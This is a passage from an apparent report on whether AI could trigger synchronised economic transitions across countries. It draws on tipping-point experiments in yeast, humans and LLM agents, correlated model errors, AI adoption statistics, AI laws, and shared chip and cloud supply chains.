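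Those populations were isolated. In *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013) linked populations by moving cells between neighbours. Fluctuations still grew before the collapse, but less than in isolated populations, possibly because exchanging cells evened out local ups and downs. If economies behave the same way, close trading partners could look calm in their national statistics while the whole group approached a tipping point.

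The links also provided a new warning sign, which Dai and colleagues call the recovery length. A patch with poor conditions thins out the populations near it, and the recovery length is the distance needed for them to get back to normal. This distance grew substantially before the collapse. It can be measured from a single map of the populations, whereas measuring fluctuations requires a long record.

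In a simple model of linked populations, recovery length grows with the square root of recovery time. Combining this relation with the earlier one-region equation, dx/dt = −x³ + x + a, gives the following values, relative to a region under no pressure.

| Pressure, as a share of the tipping point | Recovery time | Recovery length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
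| 99% | 11.9 | 3.5 |

Most of the warning comes late in the approach to a tipping point. If the pressure from AI rose steadily from zero to the tipping point over five years, the last tenth of the rise would take six months, or about two sets of quarterly statistics.

Sometimes there may be no warning. *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* cites other research in which populations declined without these warning signs. Yeast is also a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning, because people, unlike yeast, can read a forecast and decide to cut themselves off from a failing neighbour.

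### How many people it takes to change a convention

For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed. Players did not know how large their group was or whom they were playing, yet every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began to enter a different name and kept using it.

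In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25–31% confederates, that share ranged from 72% to 100%. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the one with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

Confederates can convert a whole group when they make up only a quarter of it, because people judge what is normal from a small sample. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of the players' choices by assuming that each player used the name they had met most often in roughly their last 12 games. By chance, some players meet more confederates than others. If 20% of the group are confederates, the new name is the more common one in a player's last 12 games about 1.2% of the time (with ties split evenly). Those few converts barely change what everyone else sees, and the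 process stops with under 2% of the other players converted. With 25% confederates, the new name is the more common one about 3.4% of the time, and each convert then makes the next more likely, until everyone has switched. The threshold is about 24%.

The size of the minority needed to change a group's convention depends on how far back people look. In simulations, Centola and colleagues found that little more than 10% could succeed if players remembered only four games, but 40% were needed if players remembered 100. A court that follows decades of precedent should therefore be harder for a minority to change than a fashion. Group size hardly mattered between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated people.

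In the simulations, a minority of less than 10% was enough if people valued the new convention twice as much as the old one. A firm's decision about AI is probably more like this than like the choice of a name, because AI may save the firm money even if nobody else uses it. But real people can be attached to an old way of working, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value.

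*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested something closer to a common driver. It used no confederates, and the players' own preferences shifted gradually away from an established norm. Anyone who broke the norm was penalized for differing from the others. In 96% of cases, a threshold model similar in principle to Watts's correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm.

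Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them, even when the players themselves chose the penalty for breaking it. They kept it because they set the penalty too high. A country's institutions could similarly stay unchanged for years as AI gets cheaper, even if most people in them would prefer to change.

*A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (Eker, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few laboratory experiments found a critical mass of 25–40%, and that field trials are even rarer. The paper reviews 36 articles on social tipping, most of which dealt with a single system, such as electric cars, and many of the cases came from rich countries. Observational estimates vary far more, from 0.3% of the population for some changes in language and social habits to 30–40% for the treatment of women in corporate leadership. We therefore cannot use the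 laboratory figure of a quarter to predict how many firms or countries would have to adopt AI before the rest followed.

### Conventions among AI agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave AI agents a similar game. The agents were copies of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with 24 copies in most trials. Each agent picked one of ten letters, scored 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. It could see a record of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group.

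With all four models tested, the whole group of agents came to agree on a letter, and with three of them this happened within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly as groups of 24. So a convention can spread through a population of AI agents even if nobody designs it and no agent has information about the whole group.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. In games with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is not statistically different from chance. By their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they handled mixed experience. Agents that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time, while agents with the reverse history went back to Q only 45% of the time.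 A developer who tested agents one at a time, with no history, would miss this bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The lowest figure came from groups of 48, in which 2% is a single agent. With one model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

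The differences between models are partly due to the experimental design. The agents in the groups of 48 remembered three games instead of five, and a shorter memory lowered the threshold in the simulations of human groups. But memory cannot explain the whole range, because in some models the threshold changed greatly when only the starting letter changed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and results that vary this much between models are a poor basis for predicting how 2026 models would behave.

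Barrie and Törnberg argued that the experiment might not show any collective behaviour. Language models are trained on text that describes coordination games, so they may match the game to those descriptions and reproduce the expected ending. The critics also called the agreement trivial, because agents repeat whatever has just worked. In the game with two letters, agents did repeat a successful choice 99.4% of the time.

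Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that repeating a successful choice does not by itself make a whole group agree. If every pair kept using the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters. When asked, all the models they tested described the game as having only two players. An agent acting out a memorised ending would also have no reason to give up an established letter when a minority pushed another.

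The reply makes it unlikely that the models were repeating a known result, but it does not show that agents would form conventions the same way when they negotiate contracts or route electricity, where one option is usually better than another. Every group also consisted of copies of a single model, while agents from different companies may respond differently to the same history.

### Different models, similar mistakes

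AI systems do not have to interact to behave alike. Suppose lenders in 100 countries each use an AI system to judge the risk of a certain kind of loan, and each system is typically wrong by 10%. If the errors are independent, some lenders lend too much and others too little, and the errors mostly cancel out. If the systems tend to err in the same direction, all the countries build up bad loans at the same time, without any message passing between them. The typical error of the average over n lenders is

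(typical error of one lender) × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

where r is the correlation between the errors of any two lenders.

| Correlation (r) | Typical error of the average of 100 lenders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 5.5% |
| 0.65 | 8.1% |

Even a weak correlation removes much of the protection that large numbers give.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar real models' errors are. For multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In another set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

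Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but using different suppliers reduced agreement less than one might expect. In the set of 71, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports a separate analysis of more than 130 models that also found errors growing more alike as models improved.

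But better models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak models both fail on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 12% of all questions. If two strong models both fail on 5% and agree on 74% of those, they share a wrong answer on only 3.7% of all questions. Shared mistakes become rarer, but a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

Part of the similarity may come from the tests. Accurate models tend to fail on the hardest questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, good models will appear to make the same mistake when they are right. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, also found that wrong answers are correlated across models, but that each model has its own pattern of errors, so a buyer who chooses models carefully can still get some variety.

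Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 models rated 60 résumés, and each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. On this task, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because the study measured every model's errors against the same human ratings, so any mistake in those ratings makes all the models look wrong together.

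Some applicants suit none of the jobs, so rejection by every firm is sometimes correct. When each firm could hire only one person, similar models even helped those who were hired get jobs they preferred, because a few applicants received many offers, chose the job they liked best and left the other places open. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models from different companies, even though the latest models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

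This gives firms a reason to converge on the best models, even if this makes the whole market more fragile. But in a model of competition by Raghavan (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, a firm can gain from using a different AI system from its rivals, even a less accurate one. For example, a bank could profit by avoiding a mistake that its rivals all made. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how quickly mistakes come to light, and a bad loan may take years to fail.

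### Herding by AI traders

Similar behaviour could affect many countries fastest through financial markets. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. AI traders might herd less than people if they assess the evidence with less emotional bias, but they could still all trade in the same direction because they interpret it in the same way.

Suppose traders act one after another at a fixed price, and each gets a private tip, right 70% of the time, on whether to buy or sell a share. If the first two both buy, the third should buy too, even if his own tip was to sell, because two tips outweigh one. Everyone after him is in the same position, so a wrong pair of early trades can mislead all the rest. This puts the whole market on the wrong side about 16% of the time.

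Suppose instead that none of the traders watches the others, but all use the same AI system, which also reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. They are all wrong together 30% of the time, but an experiment that measured only imitation would detect no danger because there is no herding. In this example, identical readings are about twice as dangerous as imitation. Both figures overstate the danger in a real market, where prices rise as people buy and the next trader has less reason to follow.

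Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a scenario in which herding by AI agents that trade electricity could make prices unstable. They built the scenario to identify risks, so it does not measure how often AI traders herd or whether people would herd more.

### Persistence and scale

The experiments on conventions changed behaviour but never removed the cause of the change. In the human groups, the confederates kept entering the new name until the game ended, and in the main trials with AI agents, the committed agents also stayed. The results therefore cannot show whether the groups had made a transition or whether the disruption would have ended once the confederates or committed agents left.

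The model that Centola and colleagues used predicts that once everyone has switched to a new name, the group would keep it after the confederates had left, even if a match on the old name then paid twice as much. The model's players choose the name with the highest expected payoff, which is the reward for a match multiplied by the share of recent partners who used that name. After the switch, no recent partner has used the old name, so its expected payoff is zero however large the reward. That would be hysteresis, and an experiment could test for it by withdrawing the confederates and raising the reward for the old name. People might behave differently from the model, because they can remember the old name and talk about going back.

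In yeast, a collapse lasts because the cells die. Dai and colleagues found that yeast populations became more vulnerable to disturbance near the tipping point, where a brief shock could destroy a population that would otherwise have survived. Firms can also fail, but their staff, customers and methods can move to other firms.

The experiments were also far smaller in scale than the world economy. The largest human group had 30 members, and the largest group of AI agents had 200. There are about 200 countries in the world, but they differ greatly in size and trade far more with some partners than with others, while the agents were equal and met at random.

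Only the yeast experiment linked several populations that could each tip. The experiments on conventions used separate groups, so they show how a change takes over one group but not whether it would spread to others. A closer test would link several groups with different rewards, start the change in one, and vary how often members of different groups met. If the other groups tipped only when contact was frequent, researchers could begin to estimate the coupling strengths that the mathematical models do not specify.

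## How technologies spread between countries, and how AI is spreading

The growth models assume a rate at which technology spreads between countries, and economists have estimated that rate for the past two centuries. They estimate separately when a technology reaches a country and how much the country then uses it. AI chat assistants reached most of the world within a few years, but how much people and firms use them still varies widely.

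### Arrival dates and intensity of use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse* later extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy, and found an average lag of 41 years.

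Comin and Hobijn also found that lags varied substantially between countries, so any change would start at different times in different places. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that poor countries have fallen further behind in how much they use each technology once it arrives. Late arrival explains much of the growth in the income gap during the 19th century, and lower use explains its growth during the 20th.

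To separate the two effects, Comin and Mestieri fitted curves to data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that a technology's use follows roughly the same curve everywhere, shifted sideways by the adoption lag and up or down by the intensity of use. In simplified form,

use = intensity × F(years since invention − adoption lag)

where F is the shared curve. Suppose that use takes 20 years to climb steadily from zero to its final level, and that a rich country always adopts after 5 years and ends at 100. A poor country adopts an old technology after 45 years and ends at 80, but adopts a new one after only 10 years and ends at 40.

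| Years since invention | Old technology, rich country | Old technology, poor country | New technology, rich country | New technology, poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 70 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 40 |

The new technology reaches the poor country 35 years sooner but changes the country half as much. Arrival dates alone would therefore exaggerate how much more synchronised the world had become.

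Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. This can be reconciled with Comin and Mestieri's findings, because countries can converge in their use of each technology even if every new technology starts them off further apart.

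Comin and colleagues also found that the same countries tend to lead in adopting one technology after another. Differences in adoption probably depend more on lasting features of countries, such as income and schooling, than on the particular invention, so AI would have to be unusual to reverse the order in which countries adopt technologies.

### Industry and electricity

The Industrial Revolution made a lasting change to how most people live, but it was gradual even in Britain, where it began. Economic historians such as Crafts and Harley estimate that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830. Cotton mills and ironworks transformed a few districts while much of the country still farmed and made goods by hand. Other countries followed over more than a century. The global transition was made up of many regional ones, and few people alive at the time could have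 seen more than part of it.

Electricity shows that change can be slow even after a technology arrives. David (1990) notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings and new habits, and it was easiest for firms that were building a factory anyway.

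An AI assistant needs much less preparation than electricity, which required power stations, wires and motors. Someone with a phone and an internet connection can start using one within minutes. But a firm that gives its staff an assistant and leaves every procedure unchanged resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout.

### How many people use AI

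Microsoft has the broadest international data, which estimate the share of people aged 15–64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes chat assistants. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The Global North is broadly the richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

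| Period | North | South | World | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South, so the last column hardly changes. Microsoft describes a widening divide, with use growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true when growth is measured in percentage points.

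At its pace over that period, the North would have passed the South's present level about two years earlier. A two-year delay is very short by historical standards, but it comes from comparing levels of use, whereas the 41- and 45-year averages measure the time from invention to arrival.

We can't tell from the widening gap whether the South will catch up. If the South is following the North's adoption curve two years behind, the gap will grow for a while and then close as the North runs out of new users. If the South is heading for a lower final level of use, as Comin and Mestieri's results would suggest, the gap will remain. The two cases are hard to tell apart while fewer than a third of people in either group use AI.

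The figures imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South, so it already has about two-thirds of all users. But fewer than one in five people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. If that share keeps rising by 3.7 percentage points a year, it will pass half in late 2034. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of many new products, it will pass half around the end of 2031. Neither date would mark a transition, because the figures count people as users even if they only ask a chatbot for a recipe.

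Countries within the same group can differ more than the groups do. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* puts AI use at 49.4% in Norway and 30.6% in Finland, though the two are rich neighbours. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives 29.7% for Costa Rica and 25.9% for Colombia, so Finland is much closer to them than to Norway. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* ranks the US, where many of the leading models come from, 21st with 33.0%. Living near the developers evidently has little effect on use when anyone can reach their products online.

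Microsoft estimates these figures from records of activity on its own software, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Where it has too little data, it uses the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. The data don't show differences between those countries, which matter for whether they would change together. Our World in Data also notes that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

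ETN reports that the count still leaves out some new AI services, and that Microsoft expects to raise China's share when it includes them in its next edition. Because China has so many people, this revision could noticeably raise the world total even if AI use had not changed.

### Why use differs

Part of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South comes from differences in internet access and digital skills. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North are online and 70.1% have basic digital skills, compared with 65.7% and 48.2% in the South. Dividing each region's share of AI users by its figures for access and skills gives a rough idea of how much each factor contributes to the gap.

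| Share using AI, first quarter of 2026 | North | South | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of all working-age people | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |
| Of people online | 30.5% | 23.4% | 1.30 |
| Of people with basic digital skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 |

Among people who are able to use AI, rates of use are fairly similar in the two groups. This calculation assumes that all users are online and have the skills to use AI, and that access is the same among working-age people as in the whole population. The South's lower use may therefore be due more to a lack of internet access than to different attitudes to AI.

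Language also affects when countries adopt AI. Microsoft reports that use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better at Korean. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan. Twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest were in Asia.

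Such a release encourages adoption among all speakers of the language at once. It can also lead countries to adopt AI at different times, because speakers of languages that models handle badly have to wait for a later release. But Korea and Japan also adopted other policies and products during the same period, so the models' better language skills may explain only part of the rise.

Differences between countries are larger when measured by how much people use AI than by how many people use it. Anthropic (2026) found that a country with 1% higher income per head used its Claude models about 0.7% more per head. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per head. Anthropic sells only one of several popular assistants and doesn't offer it everywhere, so this pattern may not hold for AI as a whole.

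The link between income and AI use may not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income did not predict use among these countries. Income seems to separate the richest countries from the poorest, but not to predict the order in which those in between will adopt AI.

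People also use AI for different things in different regions. Blu Radio reports that users of Microsoft's Copilot in the South ask for help with schoolwork about 32% more often than the world average, while those in the North are more likely to research purchases. Help with schoolwork could matter a great deal in twenty years but changes little about how a country produces goods now.

The value of AI at work may be even more concentrated. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's data to estimate the labour cost that AI saves in each occupation. In developing economies, virtually all of the value came from a small group of professionals. Suppose 16% of people in a country use AI, but it significantly affects the work of only programmers and consultants in the capital. The country would look moderately advanced in Microsoft's table even though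 most workers' conditions had not changed.

### From using AI to changing how work is done

Firms adopt AI more slowly than individuals, and countries rank differently on the two measures. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was about 38% in Finland and about 8% in Poland, yet in Microsoft's count of individuals, Poland is slightly ahead of Finland. The two sources cover different periods and define AI differently, but a difference this large suggests that a population's familiarity with chatbots is a poor guide to its firms' use of AI.

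The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to roughly 18% by the end of 2025, with most of that increase due to the new wording. The broader question counts a firm that uses AI to write advertisements the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it.

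Few firms seem to have reached the second stage. Portfolio's *Az élmezőnyben jár Magyarország a mesterséges intelligencia használatában* (2026) describes a Microsoft survey of more than a thousand business leaders in Central Europe. Of the senior executives, 94% used AI in their own work, but fewer than 10% of firms measured the value it created, and fewer than one project in ten got past the trial stage. Microsoft sells AI and help with adopting it, so it has a reason to stress how much firms still have to do, but less reason to report that so few trials lead to further use.

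According to the same presentation, 67% of AI's effect on business comes from redesigning jobs, management and procedures rather than from the technology alone. Firms built around AI take less than six months on average to put a new AI agent to work, while traditional firms can take as long as 15 months. A survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, in ten countries, had a similar result. The benefits workers noticed were more than twice as strongly linked to company culture, support from managers and similar factors as to their own attitudes and behaviour, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). However, these are workers' impressions, and people in well-run firms may be more positive about everything.

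Ireland has the world's third-highest share of AI users. Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* that 63% of Irish workers used AI at work in 2026, but only 40% said they had received enough training or guidance.

Software development has changed most visibly. Microsoft counted 78% more uploads of code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In Japan the increase was 129%. Proposed code changes linked to AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These figures measure activity, and the usefulness of the code may not have grown as much.

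So far the total number of programmers in the US has not fallen. Employment of software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025, to about 2.2 million, and was about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year before. Microsoft suggests that customers order more software when it is cheaper. There could still be fewer openings for beginners, and the total does not indicate how many programmers firms would have hired without AI. Even so, it shows that the way people work can change very quickly without an equally abrupt change in how many of them have jobs.

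Each of these measures is further from access and closer to a transition than the last.

| What changes | Recent evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals use AI | 18.8% of working-age people worldwide | How often, and for what |
| Firms use AI | 20% of EU firms in 2025 | Whether procedures changed |
| Firms redesign work | Fewer than one project in ten past the trial stage in Central Europe | Whether the successful ones last |
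| Output or jobs change | Much more code, and more US developers | What would have happened without AI |

None of the measures tests persistence, because AI has mostly kept getting better and cheaper.

### AI laws

Governments have begun to regulate AI at similar times but in different ways.

| Place | Law | First duties or start date | Main scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Public services, including their content and training data |
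| EU | AI Act | February 2025 | Bans on some uses, and duties that depend on risk |
| Japan | AI promotion law | 2025 | Government planning and support, without fines |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2026 | High-impact uses, and labels for AI-generated content |

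All five took effect within about two and a half years, a short span for such a new area of law. Governments also borrowed from one another. South Korea's high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk one, and New York has passed a law similar to California's for developers of powerful models. The US has no comprehensive federal AI law.

As with earlier technologies, the arrival dates of AI laws have converged more than the laws' consequences. The EU, California and Japan acted within about a year of one another, but a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan would face a different situation under each law. The EU's law treats this as a high-risk use and imposes duties on both the bank and its supplier. California's law applies to the company that developed the model, not to the bank. Japan's law sets no fines for either.

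Regulation can also make AI products arrive in different countries at different times. Meta launched its assistant in the US in September 2023 but not in the EU until March 2025, after a dispute with European regulators over its training data. Yet Ireland and France are among the five countries with the highest share of AI users, so delaying one product did not stop Europeans from using others.

Law can also synchronise countries. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to all 27 members on the same dates, although the members may still diverge if their courts and regulators enforce it differently. Passing an AI law is also only a small part of an institutional transition.

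### Whether AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate steps, each with its own limits. Even if an AI system scores well in an exam, a hospital has to test it on its own patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes and train its staff before letting it make diagnoses. Faster progress in AI research does little to shorten that work.

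Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has spread unusually fast. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they point out that this amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Comparing AI's spread with that of the personal computer is also misleading, because a computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot can be free.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, by contrast, calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history, because more than 1.2 billion people used it in less than three years. It spread that quickly because chat assistants could use the internet connections and phones that people already had, whereas the internet itself had required new cables and computers.

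The evidence supports Microsoft on how quickly AI reaches new countries, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly people change the way they work with it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 2026 Microsoft was measuring AI use in 147 economies. Counting from ChatGPT's launch makes the adoption lag look especially short, because researchers had been working on the underlying neural networks since the 1940s. But poor countries are now only about two years behind rich ones at present levels of use, while work redesigned around AI remains rare almost everywhere. If countries start using AI at around the same time, the pace of a global transition depends mainly on how quickly each region changes afterwards.

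Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and an organisation has to change as a whole, but weaker for work that a firm can hand over completely. A firm that buys finished translations doesn't have to reorganise if its supplier replaces translators with AI, and may not even notice. The translators could therefore lose their jobs as soon as the technology is good enough.

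New firms can also avoid reorganisation, because a firm that starts with AI agents has no old procedures to redesign, much as the owner of a new factory had no belts and shafts to remove. If such firms take customers from older ones, an industry can change faster than its older firms can reorganise. The new firms would still need to win customers' trust, get licences and raise money, which takes longer in medicine or banking than in advertising.

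### If AI removes the shortage of skills

Unlike electricity, AI may help people adopt it. An assistant that understands speech could help someone who finds a computer hard to use, and a coding agent could connect a firm's old database to a new system when the firm cannot find engineers to do it. The longest delays in adoption might then shrink the most.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of the first effect. Suppose AI became so easy to use that everyone online was as likely to use it as people with basic digital skills are now. In the first quarter of 2026, use would have been about 35% in the North and 21% in the South, instead of 27.5% and 15.4%. The ratio between them would have fallen from 1.79 to 1.68, but the gap would have grown from 12 to 14 percentage points, because more people in the North are online. Without the skills barrier, internet access would matter more.

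About 70% of the world's people are online, so most people could use AI over existing connections. The rest are concentrated in the global South, where a third of people have no internet access. Software can do little to speed up the building of the power lines and phone masts they need.

For firms, the benefit of better AI depends on why they are slow to adopt it. If traditional firms take 15 months to introduce an agent because they lack engineers, AI that can do the engineering might bring them close to the six months that firms built around AI take. If they are slow because managers cannot agree on whose job should change, or because nobody wants to be responsible for the agent's mistakes, better AI may help only a little. The surveys of workers and executives support the second explanation more, but most respondents had used AI as an assistant and might answer differently about systems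 that can carry out a whole project.

Poor countries have the most to gain from cheap expertise because they have the fewest experts. That should speed up their adoption of AI and bring the timing of change closer to that in rich countries. But the changes themselves could still differ, because lower wages give firms in poor countries less reason to replace workers. The same AI system could lead to layoffs in a rich country and better service from existing staff in a poor one.

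## Chips, clouds, models and finance that many regions share

Countries differ widely in how much they use AI, but nearly all get it from the same few companies. A customer-service assistant in Nairobi may use a model trained in California, which runs in an Irish data centre on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Trouble at any one of these suppliers could affect many countries at once. How abrupt the effect was would depend on how soon users noticed it, and how long it lasted would depend partly on how quickly they could find a replacement.

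| Link | Who depends on it | Users notice a failure within | Substitute | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model run by its developer | Firms whose software calls on it | Seconds | Another model | Hours to months |
| Cloud region | Firms and governments whose systems run there | Seconds | Another region or provider | Minutes if prepared, months if not |
| Undersea cable | Countries with few other routes | Seconds | Other cables, satellites | Seconds to weeks |
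| Power grid | Everyone connected to it | Seconds | Generators | Seconds to hours, but years for new plants |
| Share and bond markets | Savers and borrowers | Minutes to weeks | Other lenders, central banks | Days to years |
| Advanced chips | Cloud companies and their customers | Months | Older chips, new factories | Years |
| Lithography machines | Makers of advanced chips | A year or more | None at the most advanced level | Many years |

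These times are rough estimates, but they differ so much that their order is fairly reliable. The fastest links are mostly the easiest to repair, so their failures tend to cause temporary disruptions. The slow links could hold AI back for years.

### Chips that keep working after the factories stop

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those Nvidia designs for AI. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. AI chips also need very fast memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US.

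If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, AI services would carry on, because the chips already in data centres would still work. Suppose the world's AI computing power normally doubles every year and 10% of existing chips wear out annually. Two years after production stopped, the world would still have 81% of the computing power it started with, but only about 20% of what it would otherwise have had. Companies that planned to expand would suffer long before most existing users did.

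Replacing the factories would be slow. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. After a crisis, several countries would want new factories at once and compete for the same machines. ASML delivered 44 of these machines in 2024.

A chip shortage would therefore weaken the driver of change in most of the world at once. It could also make countries diverge, because suppliers would have to choose whom to serve. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* carried a Financial Times headline that Nvidia had halted chip shipments to four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore.

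### Clouds, cables and power

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, the computing power and storage that firms rent rather than own. They group their data centres into geographic regions. A customer can keep a second copy of its systems in another region, but has to pay for equipment it rarely uses. If both regions rely on the same login service and that service fails, the copy is useless.

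Income Magazine's *BCE* reports a European Central Bank (ECB) finding that about a third of cyber incidents at euro area banks between early 2025 and September 2026 came from suppliers, mainly providers of computer systems. Most of the largest suppliers are based outside the EU. The ECB added that outsourcing can also make banks safer, because large suppliers often get early access to the best AI models for cyber defence and have the staff to use them. A bank that left the cloud to avoid a shared failure might therefore suffer more failures of its own.

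Undersea cables carry about 99% of data between continents. Ships' anchors, fishing gear and earthquakes damage them roughly 150 to 200 times a year, but most users never notice because the traffic takes another route. Repairs can take weeks, so a country with only one or two cables is much more exposed. Even then, a break mostly isolates that country and leaves the rest of the world connected.

Electricity is even more local, since no power line crosses the Atlantic or the Pacific and the mainland US alone has three largely separate grids. A blackout in Virginia cannot directly cause one in Germany, although it could stop a German firm's software that runs there. AI also depends on grids far more than they depend on it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

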